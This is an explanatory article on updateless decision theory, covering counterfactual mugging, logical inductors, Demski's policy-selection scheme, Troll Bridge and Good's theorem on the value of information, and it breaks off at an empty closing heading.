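# Choosing a Prior by Intuition or by Empirical Testing in Decision Theory

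## Priors, policies and the decision not to update

In decision theory, a prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it considers some body of information. In most accounts of rational choice, the agent revises these probabilities as it learns and acts on the revised ones, so the prior matters mainly at the start, and enough evidence can correct a poor one. In a smaller group of theories, the prior has a lasting role because the agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned certain facts, even when those facts make the plan look like a mistake. Following the plan can benefit the agent when others predict what it will do. But the plan is only as good as the prior behind it, and an agent that keeps to the plan has given up the usual means of correcting the prior. The choice of prior therefore matters far more in these theories than in others, and it is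 an open question whether human intuition or testing against outcomes can guide it.

### Choosing before and after looking

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a woman who lives there decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. She would pay $2 to avoid carrying it and $10 to avoid a soaking. The 30% is her prior. Then she looks at the sky, which is dark on 80% of the mornings before rain and on 20% of the mornings before a dry day. Out of 100 mornings, 24 are dark and followed by rain, and 14 are dark but followed by a dry day, so a dark sky should raise her probability of rain to 24 in 38, or about 63%. A clear sky should lower it to 6 in 62, or about 10%. Revising probabilities this way is called updating.

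The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Under a dark sky, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of about $6.30 and carrying it costs $2, so she carries it. Under a clear sky, leaving it at home has an expected cost of about $1, so she leaves it.

She could also decide before she looks at the sky, by choosing a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing she might observe. With two kinds of sky and two actions, there are four policies, and the prior is enough to rank them.

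| Policy | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|
| Carry only under a dark sky | $1.36 |
| Always carry | $2.00 |
| Never carry | $3.00 |
| Carry only under a clear sky | $3.64 |

Under the best policy, she does exactly what she would have done after looking and updating. This is because her costs on dark mornings depend only on what she does on dark mornings, and likewise for clear ones, so she can minimise the total by minimising each part separately. The table also shows why people normally want information. The best she can do without looking at the sky is $2.00 a day, and looking saves her 64 cents of that.

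### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods diverge when the result under one observation depends on what the agent would have done under another. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described the standard case, given here with smaller sums. An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $1,000 if so and nothing if not.

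Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

while the policy of refusing is worth $0. Now the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this gives tails a probability of zero, and the $1,000 drops out of the sum. Paying means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing. The plan that was worth $450 a moment ago now looks pointless.

In Nesov's version the prize is $10,000, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950. He set up the game so that whether the agent pays depends entirely on how it reasons. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it cannot have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. Such a contract would give it an ordinary reason to pay. The deal will never recur, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

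One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered an everyday version. A company sells lottery tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and one of the last two tickets is the winner. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Many people feel that they owe it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers objected that this case differs from the original because you have a long relationship with your neighbour and want him to do such favours again. The example also includes no condition that he would have kept the winnings from someone who would not have repaid him. These objections are fair, and people may be willing to repay him more because of gratitude and future dealings than because of any view about policies.

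The predictor need not be perfect. If it judges the agent correctly with probability *q*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the paying policy is worth −$50 + $500*q* and the refusing policy $500(1 − *q*). Paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 55%. With Nesov's larger prize the threshold falls to 50.5%, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance.

### Updateless and updateful agents

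An updateful agent chooses each action using beliefs updated on everything it has learned so far. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be evidence for, are both updateful as philosophers usually state them. Both refuse to pay after heads. Yet both favour committing to pay if the chance comes early enough, as the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. The causal theory favours committing only before the predictor has examined the agent, because a later commitment cannot affect the prediction, whereas the evidential theory favours it at any time before the agent sees the coin. Decision theorists call this conflict between the earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency.

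An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and keeps to it after learning more. Wei Dai set out the first theory of this kind in 2009, but soon had to revise it because it used the prior but chose each action separately. Suppose such an agent sees how a coin lands and can take either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. It may take $10 on heads because it expects that it would take $10 on tails. Dai's second version avoids this by comparing whole policies, and so finds that taking $20 either way is best.

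The same reasoning applies when there is no unusually accurate predictor. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals a small sum. Carrying out the threat would now leave her worse off and recover nothing, so under standard game theory she should let it go. But Bob would not have stolen from someone he expected to follow through. If people rarely steal from those who carry out their threats, the policy of carrying them out has little downside, and an updateless Alice may keep to it. Whether the downside is small depends on her prior about thieves.

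Despite their name, updateless agents can respond to what they observe. For example, they can follow the umbrella policy, which gives different actions for different skies. An updateless agent that sees the coin land heads knows that it landed heads, but does not re-rank its policies as though tails had never been possible.

An agent can also be updateless about some facts and not others. Many intermediate types exist between an agent that fixes its whole policy at the outset and one that updates on everything, and they cannot all be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, one agent may keep its prior about coin tosses but update on what it learns about other people, while another does the reverse, and neither is more updateless than the other.

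Full updatelessness has consequences that make some middle position attractive. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski (2024) imagined that the predictor returns a week later with the same request and explains that it is using the same coin toss. The original prior still gives the coin an even chance of tails, so the agent pays again. At $100 a week, it will have paid $5,200 within a year on a coin it has known all along to have landed heads. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses a different problem: an agent may choose its policy without having thought of some possibility at all, which is worse than having thought it unlikely. The paper proposes that the agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, and then judge its plan again by the revised prior.

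Even in the simple mugging, the best policy depends on the agent's prior. A reader of Nesov's piece imagined a contrary predictor that rewards only agents who would have refused the original one. Suppose this reward is also $1,000, and the agent meets the contrary predictor with probability *p* and the original one otherwise. The payer can then expect $450(1 − *p*) and the refuser $1,000*p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below 9/29, about 31%. Some readers thought this beside the point because, in the story, the original predictor has already turned up and said what it wants. But an agent that relies on this has updated on the predictor's arrival, and someone has to explain why it may do that but not update on the coin. If the agent judges before the predictor arrives, the right choice depends on *p*. It should pay if it judges after the explanation but before the toss, and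 refuse if it judges after the toss.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

So far the uncertainty has been about an event. An agent can also be uncertain about something that calculation alone would settle, which is called logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a computer whose output we have not seen. The output might depend on a coin toss, which we cannot work out by thinking. But if the computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, we could find the answer by doing the same calculation ourselves.

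Standard probability theory does not allow this second kind of doubt. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian reasoner, unlike a real one, would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid on even. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives each case 50%, provided that the predictor did not pick the digit for its parity, so the policy of paying is again worth $450. There is no toss to wait for, so the agent can lose its reason to pay just by thinking long enough to work out the digit.

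It is also unclear what the predictor is supposed to check, because an even digit of pi, unlike a coin that landed heads, could not have come out otherwise. Nesov answered that the predictor can find where the agent's program computes the digit's parity, substitute the opposite result and run the altered program. One critic replied that this has no objective answer, because the outcome depends on how the predictor chooses to alter the program, and asked what an agent would do if 0 were odd. The same critic granted that there is a fact about what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was odd, since one can run the program on that input. Read that way, the puzzle is sound and still separates updateless from updateful agents.

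*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) draws the awkward conclusion that an agent with a fixed prior over mathematics would keep paying even once the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Too much ignorance is also a problem. Demski remarks in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that we want an agent updateless enough to pay up, but not so updateless that it fails to understand the game and does something random.

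### Prices for mathematical statements

To apply any of this, an agent needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The best-developed source is the logical inductor, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The algorithm publishes a list of prices each day, while a slower process produces proofs.

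The prices fail if a trader can exploit them. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents for ever. A trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof had appeared, gain 50 cents on each, without limit and at very little risk. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited gains from it while risking only a limited loss. To build one, the algorithm combines many traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. It adds more traders each day.

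In the long run, such prices behave very well. If there is no quick way to predict some remote digit of pi, the price of the claim that it is a 7 settles near 10 cents and stays there until the algorithm can calculate the digit. Early prices deserve much less trust, because the algorithm has taken few traders into account and may have missed patterns that a later trader would spot easily. The guarantees also concern only the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may be. The definition permits a finite run of foolish prices because a trader can make only a finite profit from it.

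An updateless agent could use the prices from some early day as its prior, but its behavior would then depend on which day it used. Let *x* be the probability, on that day, that the digit is even. The policy of paying is worth −$100*x* + $1,000(1 − *x*), which is positive when *x* is below 10/11, or about 91%. If the agent takes its prior from a day after the algorithm has worked out that the digit is even, *x* is close to 1 and the agent refuses to pay. If it uses a very early day, *x* might be 95% for no good reason, and it would again refuse. Worse, the price of a statement about how the predictor's program works could be just as arbitrary, and the agent would then be choosing a policy for a game it had misunderstood.

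An intermediate day would work for this digit and this game, but the agent has to fix the day before it knows which digits and games it will meet. One could try to set the day with a formula based on the agent's computing power, though there are arguments that no formula suits every situation. If an agent is to act on an early prior, it is still unclear who chooses the prior and the day, and on what evidence.

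## How an early, ignorant reasoner can direct a later, informed one

An agent can act on an early prior by splitting its reasoning into two stages. An early reasoner, the selector, thinks briefly and chooses a policy, which a later reasoner, the executor, carries out after thinking for much longer. The executor may by then know the digit of pi, the predictor's program and other facts, but the selector has to decide how the executor will use this knowledge before either of them has it.

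In principle, an agent loses nothing by choosing policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that it can always choose the policy of acting on everything it observes, whereas an agent that always acts on everything it observes cannot imitate every other policy. The paper traces the idea to Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and to Dai. But the advantage depends on the agent knowing which policy is best, and an ignorant agent may not know.

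### Delegating to a better reasoner

The selector's job is easy when the agent is uncertain only about events. Standard models assume that the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing, so its reasoning never improves. It can write out its whole policy in advance, and its later selves need only look up what to do. The woman with the umbrella can read in her policy what she will do in each case before she looks at the sky.

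An agent that is uncertain about mathematics becomes a better reasoner over time. It cannot list in advance everything it might work out and choose an action for each possibility. Just 20 yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a full policy needs an action for each. So the early agent has to choose a program for its later self to run. If it cannot foresee what that program will conclude, it is handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. This is a case of what researchers call robust delegation, in which a limited agent, such as a person, tries to direct a more capable one, such as an AI system, without losing control of it. The agent is stable only if its later self keeps following a plan that was simple enough for the early self to understand.

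An agent could avoid the problem by having no selector. It would run a logical inductor for as long as it could and take the action with the highest expected value. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a game in which such an agent does badly. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows a bit (0 or 1) that a much more powerful predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

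Suppose the reward is $100 and each value of the bit is equally likely. The policy of taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 is worth

0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + $100) = $57.50.

An agent that simply acts on what it knows takes $10 either way and gets nothing more. Once it has computed that the bit is 0, it has no reason to give up $5 for a reward it cannot receive.

### Policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way to win games like this. The agent faces a series of problems, and in problem number *n* it can run a logical inductor for *n* days before it acts. It chooses its policy much earlier, after *f*(*n*) days, where *f* is a function fixed in advance. Demski's example is *f*(*n*) = log *n*. With base-2 logarithms rounded down, an agent that has a million days before it acts chooses its policy after 19 days.

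Write *m* for *f*(*n*). The scheme then has three lines:

best(*n*) = the policy *p* in Πₙ with the highest Eₘ[ *U*(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p* ]

policy(*n*) = a random member of Πₙ if explore(*n*) is true, and best(*n*) otherwise

*A*(*n*) = the action that policy(*n*) gives when applied to Pₙ

Pₙ stands for the inductor's prices on day *n*, which are the executor's beliefs. Πₙ is the set of policies the selector considers, each of which is a program that takes Pₙ and returns an action. *U*(*x*) is the agent's payoff in problem *x*, and Eₘ is the expected value according to the prices on day *m*, which are the selector's beliefs. The vertical bar means "given that". *A*(*n*) is the action the agent takes. The executor's beliefs are used only in the last line, after the selector has chosen a policy.

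The first line refers to a problem *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be too large for the selector. After 19 days, the market may not yet trade in statements as long as those about problem 1,000,000. The selector therefore considers an unspecified problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575, the range that would give it the same 19 days, and chooses one policy for the whole range. Demski thought this would do little harm, since the policy can consult the executor's beliefs about the actual problem and adapt.

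The selector still needs good beliefs about *x* after very little time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that traders force an inductor's prices to reflect any pattern that someone could find efficiently. Demski assumed an inductor that withstands traders with far more computing time than usual, so its prices must reflect more patterns.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, an agent could adopt the policy of paying if the digit is even. It could also adopt the policy of taking whichever action has the highest expected value on day *n*, which would make it an ordinary updateful agent. So an updateless agent may choose to be updateful when that looks best from its prior, as Martín Soto explained in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. But it has to decide beforehand which later facts its actions may depend on.

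Most of the policies that interested Demski are short programs that leave the hard thinking to the executor. This makes the selector's job more manageable. An earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, suggested that an agent might gain a lot from policies about just a few key beliefs, such as how likely another player is to cooperate, but it left open exactly what a suitably small set of policies would be.

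The set Πₙ grows with *n* so that it will eventually include the best policy. If it grows too fast, the estimates for most of its members may be badly wrong, and the policy with the highest estimate is then likely to be overrated. Demski relied on traders to correct this. Suppose the winning policies are typically worth $3 less than estimated. A trader may not be able to predict exactly which policy will win, but it can find all those within $1 of the top and bet that they are overpriced. It makes money until the estimates come down. The set must grow slowly enough for a trader to do this in the time available. Demski did not calculate the rate but thought it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

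Occasionally, the agent picks a policy at random. Otherwise, it might start out believing that taking a $10 bill would cost it $10, always take a $5 bill instead, and never discover its mistake. The selector must be unable to predict when the agent will explore, because if it could predict which policy it would choose, it might have no sensible estimates for the others. But everyone else should be able to predict the exploration. *Predictable Exploration* observes that an agent that explores unpredictably learns only what happens when it surprises people, which is of little use in games where the payoff depends on what others expect. Stopping the selector early meets both requirements. A predictor that runs for longer can still work out when the agent will explore and which policy it will try.

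### When the digit is too hard for the selector

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent eventually pays if the digit is too hard to compute by day *f*(*n*). In that case, the selector chooses the policy of paying, and the executor still follows it after calculating that the digit is even.

Suppose the inductor can compute a certain digit by day 100, and the executor has a million days. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, the selector gets 1,000 days, learns that the digit is even and refuses. If *f*(*n*) is log *n*, the selector gets 19 days and pays, provided its beliefs on day 19 are reasonable.

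One can always choose a slower-growing *f* so that the agent pays on easier digits too, but the selector then takes longer to become competent. If the inductor's prices are too erratic to trust before day 100, a selector on the square-root rule reaches that day when the executor is at day 10,000. On the logarithmic rule, the executor must reach about day 10³⁰. Until then, a competent executor follows instructions from a selector whose prices are still unreliable. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

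Because *f* keeps growing, the selector can eventually compute any given digit, so the agent is updateless about that digit only temporarily. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, describes policy selection as partial updatelessness and questions whether full updatelessness is achievable.

### When the agent can outthink the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one, which here contains $100. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. The predictor runs its inductor only to day *g*(*n*), which is earlier than day *n*, so the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and work out what is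 in the closed box.

Whatever prediction the agent works out, it gets $100 more by taking both boxes, so an agent that reasons this way will regularly take both. The predictor cannot follow all the agent's thinking, but in the long run it learns to expect this and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets only $100 because it worked out the prediction before choosing.

Policy selection avoids this if *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*). The selector then has to choose before it can work out the prediction, while the predictor has time to work out what the selector chose. The selector therefore treats the contents of the closed box as depending on its policy, and expects $1,000,000 from taking only that box. The executor later confirms that the money is there and leaves the $100 behind. If *f*(*n*) were larger than *g*(*n*), the selector could already know the prediction and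 would have the same reason as the executor to take both boxes.

The best policy depends on how the predictor turns its expectations into money. If it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to leave the $100, the agent can leave it just over 95% of the time and take it otherwise, for an average gain of almost $5. Now suppose that the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence. An agent that leaves the $100 with probability *r* can expect

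$1,000,000*r* + $100(1 − *r*),

so it does best to leave the $100 every time.

An early stage of an inductor has an advantage over a short search for proofs. In the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*, one contributor considered an agent that acts only on what it can prove and faces a predictor with stronger axioms. The agent has to act early enough that the predictor can prove what it will do, but late enough to have proved that the predictor is reliable. There is very probably no moment when both conditions hold, because formal systems have great difficulty proving that they, or stronger systems, are trustworthy. An inductor is much more likely to have such a moment, because it can learn to trust the predictor without a proof.

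The choice of *f* matters less if the selector receives the crucial information from the start. Demski imagined an agent whose creator inspected its program and ran it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. If the selector does not yet know whether the agent exists, it can treat the agent's existence as depending on the policy and choose to plant. But it seems natural to give the agent some axioms about itself, or input from its senses. The selector could then infer that the agent exists before choosing a policy, so even a very slow *f* might not help.

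Two agents that use policy selection may also have different functions *f*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Demski thought that a selector might choose a policy of cooperating with a probability slightly above the executor's estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate. Two players with this policy would draw each other towards cooperation. But *Predictable Exploration* warns that a shrewd opponent could defect until the policy became more generous. Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the players had different functions, but did not know how.

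### Troll Bridge

Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails in Troll Bridge, however slowly *f* grows. In this problem, the agent gets $5 for staying put and $10 for crossing a bridge safely. But if the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Crossing is otherwise safe, so the agent should stay put only when it is exploring.

A poor prior could prevent the agent from learning this. If the selector initially believes the bridge is dangerous, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time. The agent's experience then appears to confirm that belief. Demski argued that a good prior would not help either, and sketched a proof.

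Suppose that by day *f*(*n*) the selector has a proof that crossing yields nothing, but the agent crosses anyway. If *n* is large enough for the selector's estimates to agree with its proofs, the selector values crossing at $0 and staying at $5, so its best policy is to stay. An agent that crosses must then be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields nothing, crossing does yield nothing.

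Nothing so far shows that such a proof exists, but the agent can go through the same reasoning itself. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The agent has just proved this about the statement that crossing yields nothing, so it can prove the statement itself. From then on, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge always blows up on those occasions, so nothing contradicts the proof.

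A slower *f* only postpones the result, because the selector will eventually have time to find the proof as long as *f* keeps growing. In the mugging, by contrast, the delay has a benefit, since a slower *f* lets the agent pay on digits that are easier to compute.

Paul Christiano replied to Demski that he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought about it carefully. He was wary of the condition that *n* be "sufficiently large" and of the appeal to Löb's theorem. To test the argument, he proposed imagining a trader who has 90% of the market's initial wealth and really wants the agent to cross. If this trader could keep the estimated value of crossing high despite the proof, the selector might still choose to cross, and the argument would fail.

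Demski replied that some inductors raise a statement's price to its maximum as soon as they have a proof, in which case the trader would immediately lose its influence. Other inductors only come to believe proofs quickly. He would have been surprised if this made much difference, but he could see how it might block the argument. He had not checked the proof in detail and agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly, so Troll Bridge is better regarded as a probable failure than a proven one.

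### How slow should *f* be?

Demski called policy selection "a dirty hack", but said it cleanly solved more problems than any other he knew of. To work well, the selector has to choose a policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever the agent should be updateless about. Demski offered no principled way to find that point. His results concern the agent's long-run behavior, which takes longer to appear when *f* is slow. He thought he would be surprised if a principled method existed, but also if nothing formal could be said about the choice.

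Running the scheme with several versions of *f* to see which did best would also be difficult. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors would show what good reasoning about logical facts looks like, and compared them with an uncomputable ideal for predicting the world. They did not intend the inductors for practical use, so a test of *f* would need a simpler substitute, and a function that worked well with the substitute might not work well with a logical inductor.

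Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then what to do about any it found. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging or respond sensibly. He also doubted that an agent could sort all information into things to ignore and things to update on. The more general question is how the agent wants to respond to a piece of information, and there are many possible policies. The executor in the mugging, for instance, pays if the digit is even and collects if it is odd, so it does not ignore the digit.

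Christiano asked whether the scheme differed from Dai's second version of updateless decision theory, which also compares whole policies. Demski said that his could be defined precisely, whereas Dai's could not, and that his was only mostly updateless, to a degree determined by *f*. He knew of no problem that his scheme would solve but Dai's would be expected to get wrong. Its main advantage was precision, but someone has to choose the function *f*.

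Another weakness is that the selector chooses only once. If a problem calls for a series of actions, the executor follows the same policy throughout, even if further thought would have led the selector to a better one. Some policies may include a search for improvements, but nothing ensures that the selector will pick one of these or that the search will be sensible. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about its policy while staying consistent with its earlier choices. He later returned to the question of consistency. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) outlines conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory.

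### Adding another level

If a selector with *f*(*n*) days may already know too much, an even earlier reasoner could decide how to use it. *Predictable Exploration* had raised the possibility of an agent that decides how to decide, through as many stages as necessary. It also asked which stage was the earliest one could safely trust with power, and said it was unclear what "sensible" should mean.

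Richard Ngo proposed a specific version in the discussion of Demski's scheme. The agent runs the inductor for only *f*(*f*(*n*)) days, then uses its beliefs at that point to decide how the selector at *f*(*n*) should choose a policy for the executor at *n*. Ngo asked whether there was any reason to think this would not be enough, at least for large *n*.

Under the logarithmic rule, if the executor has a million days, the selector gets 19 days, as before, and the new reasoner above it gets 4. If the inductor can compute the digit in the mugging on day 10, an agent with a single selector refuses to pay, because the selector already knows that the digit is even. In Ngo's version, the reasoner with 4 days does not know the digit, and it could tell the selector to choose a policy as though even and odd were equally likely, but to use its other knowledge freely. The agent would then pay, and the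 selector could apply 19 days of thought to the rest of the problem.

This is better than cutting the selector's time to 4 days, because the earliest reasoner does not have to find a good policy for the executor by itself. But it still has to give the selector good instructions, and its beliefs after 4 days may be wild. The selector must follow those instructions even if it sees a mistake in them. For the earliest reasoner to get even 19 days, the executor would need 2 to the power of 524,288 days, a number with more than 150,000 digits.

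Soto gave essentially this reply to Ngo. He agreed that extra levels are intuitively attractive and can help in some cases, and he and his collaborators had used some in their own work. His CV lists a 2023 technical report on the subject, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, written with Demski and Alex Appel. Each added level gives the agent another way to avoid using information that it would be better off not using, but it also leaves more to a very early selector, which will make sillier decisions. Someone still has to say how fast *f* should grow. Demski told Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, while Soto argued that the choice has no general solution.

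## Why no rule for choosing what to ignore works everywhere

Soto's claim that the choice has no general solution applies to more than the function *f*. An agent could instead sort facts by subject, by how hard they are to compute or by who supplied them, and his argument would count against all of these rules. He gave it informally, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Learning a fact helps an agent in some situations and costs it a strategic advantage in others.
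2. If the agent decides whether to use a fact after learning it, and the decision depends on what it learned, it has already used the fact.
3. If the agent decides beforehand, it relies on its prior beliefs about the situations it will meet.
4. So an agent can do well in every situation only if it already knows which facts to ignore, or happens to have a suitable prior.

The parity of a distant digit of pi illustrates the first step. Knowing the parity might help the agent with other mathematics, but an agent that acts on that knowledge in the mugging will refuse to pay and so give up a policy worth $450.

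The second step is an objection to learning everything first and then deciding what to use. An agent that has learned that the digit is even would pay $100 for nothing by ignoring this, so it decides to use the fact, and a good predictor will have foreseen that. The agent could resolve to ignore the digit whatever it turns out to be, but that is just being updateless about the digit. It could also sort facts by some feature other than their content, for example by ignoring every digit of pi after the thousandth. This avoids the second objection, but someone had to choose the cutoff, which raises the third.

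Soto thought that the two dangers facing a selector were one problem, updating on the wrong amount of information. Wild beliefs come from updating on too little, and refusing to pay comes from updating on too much. To find the right amount, the selector would have to know which information to use and which to ignore. It could work this out by thinking for a long time, but by then it would have learned the things it should have ignored.

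The problem goes away if the agent knows which situations it will face. Soto imagined an agent that will need the digit only if a quiz-show host asks for it. This agent can plan to compute the digit when asked, give the answer and then forget it, and it will still pay in every mugging. If it knew that it would face just one mugging, it could commit to paying in that one and study pi as much as it liked. Agents usually don't know their future situations in advance, and the third step depends on this.

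### Good's theorem

The first step seems to contradict a well-known result. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free information before deciding never lowers an agent's expected value. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

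The umbrella example shows why the theorem holds. A woman who looks at the sky can choose the option with the smaller loss for each kind of sky. If she does not look, she has to choose the same option for both, so her loss under each kind of sky is at least as large as the loss from the better option for that sky.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, give the general form:

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(*h* and *p*) *a*(*h*) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(*h* and *p*) *a*(*h*)

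Here *p* is what the agent might observe, *h* is the state of the world that fixes its payoff, Cr is the agent's prior, and *a*(*h*) is the payoff of act *a* in state *h*. The agent chooses a separate act for each observation on the left side, and one act for all of them on the right.

The proof assumes that making the observation does not affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging. If the agent will look at the coin and then do whatever seems best, the predictor can foresee that it will refuse to pay on heads, and will pay it nothing on tails. The payoff on tails then depends on the choice on heads, so the sum no longer splits into separate parts.

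A causal decision theorist can have reason to avoid information even when it is irrelevant to the choice. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent who can take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if it expected the agent not to look. The agent thinks these equally likely, so it can take the white box without looking and expect $1. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its present beliefs. A causal decision theorist should therefore avoid looking.

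According to Wheeler, the standard way to save the theorem from apparent exceptions is to say that the information in them is not really free, because learning it has a hidden cost that the agent should weigh like any other. In the mugging, deciding after the toss would cost $450. This is a reasonable description of the case, but it does not help a selector much, because the selector needs a prior to estimate the cost of learning something before it learns it.

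Good's theorem can also fail when there is no predictor. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. An observer can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she cannot rule out 52 or 54, so she thinks an even position is twice as likely as an odd one. Wherever the hand points, a glance at the clock makes her think the wrong answer is more likely, and leads her to pay 60 cents for a losing bet. Good assumed that the things an agent might learn do not overlap, and here they do. The theorem may also fail for an agent that dislikes risk, because Good assumed that the agent cares only about expected value.

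Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle: you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. You don't need to learn the answer yourself. For example, you could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of copper and another if it is not. You lose none of your original options, because you could also program it to place the same bet either way. The principle still holds in the mugging as long as the predictor responds only to what the agent does, since choosing a policy before the toss is a way to make the act depend on the result. However, the agent still has to rank the policies.

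### Two predictors that look the same

Suppose there are two predictors. One is honest and plays the game as Nesov described it. The other is a fraud who also tosses a coin and asks for $100 on heads, but never rewards anyone on tails. They look alike and tell the same story, and neither the selector nor the executor can tell them apart in time.

The policy of paying is worth $450 with the honest predictor and −$50 with the fraud. Refusing is worth nothing with either. If the selector thinks the predictor is honest with probability *h*, paying is worth

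$450*h* − $50(1 − *h*) = $500*h* − $50,

so it should pay only if *h* is above 10%.

No policy is best with both predictors. An agent that always pays loses money to the fraud, one that always refuses misses out with the honest predictor, and one that pays some of the time does less well than it could with either. More computation will not help if the agent has no relevant facts to compute from. Paying the $100 would not reveal which predictor it faces, because either one would take the money and leave. Evidence about the predictor's past payments would help, but the agent would still need a prior to judge how far to trust it. The prior decides the choice of policy only when nothing else can. If the executor could reliably expose the fraud before paying, for example, the selector could choose to pay only honest predictors, provided the honest predictor does not object to being checked.

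In a related example from Demski and colleagues, the same evidence can be worth using with one predictor and worth ignoring with another. The predictor uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. Suppose the stakes are again $100 and $1,000, and all 20 demonstration tosses land heads. The probability of heads on the final toss is then 21/22, or about 95%.

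If the final toss lands tails, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done on heads. In the first version of the game, it asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same 20 tosses. Paying after 20 heads is then worth

−$100 × 21/22 + $1,000 × 1/22 = −$50,

so the agent should use the evidence and refuse.

In the second version, the predictor considers every sequence of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, and gives the reward with the overall probability that the agent would pay. An agent that always pays can expect $450, because heads and tails are equally likely when averaged over all possible biases. Refusing after 20 heads would save it $100 one time in 22, or about $4.55 on average. But 20 heads come up one time in 21, so refusing in that case also lowers the probability of the reward by 1/21, at an average cost of $23.81. The agent should therefore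 ignore the demonstration and pay.

A rule that sorts facts by their subject cannot get both versions right, because the agent sees the same 20 tosses in each. An agent that does not know which version it is playing must weigh an average loss of $2.38 in the first against an average gain of $19.26 in the second. It should pay after 20 heads only if it gives the second version a probability above 11%.

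### Priors in prediction and in action

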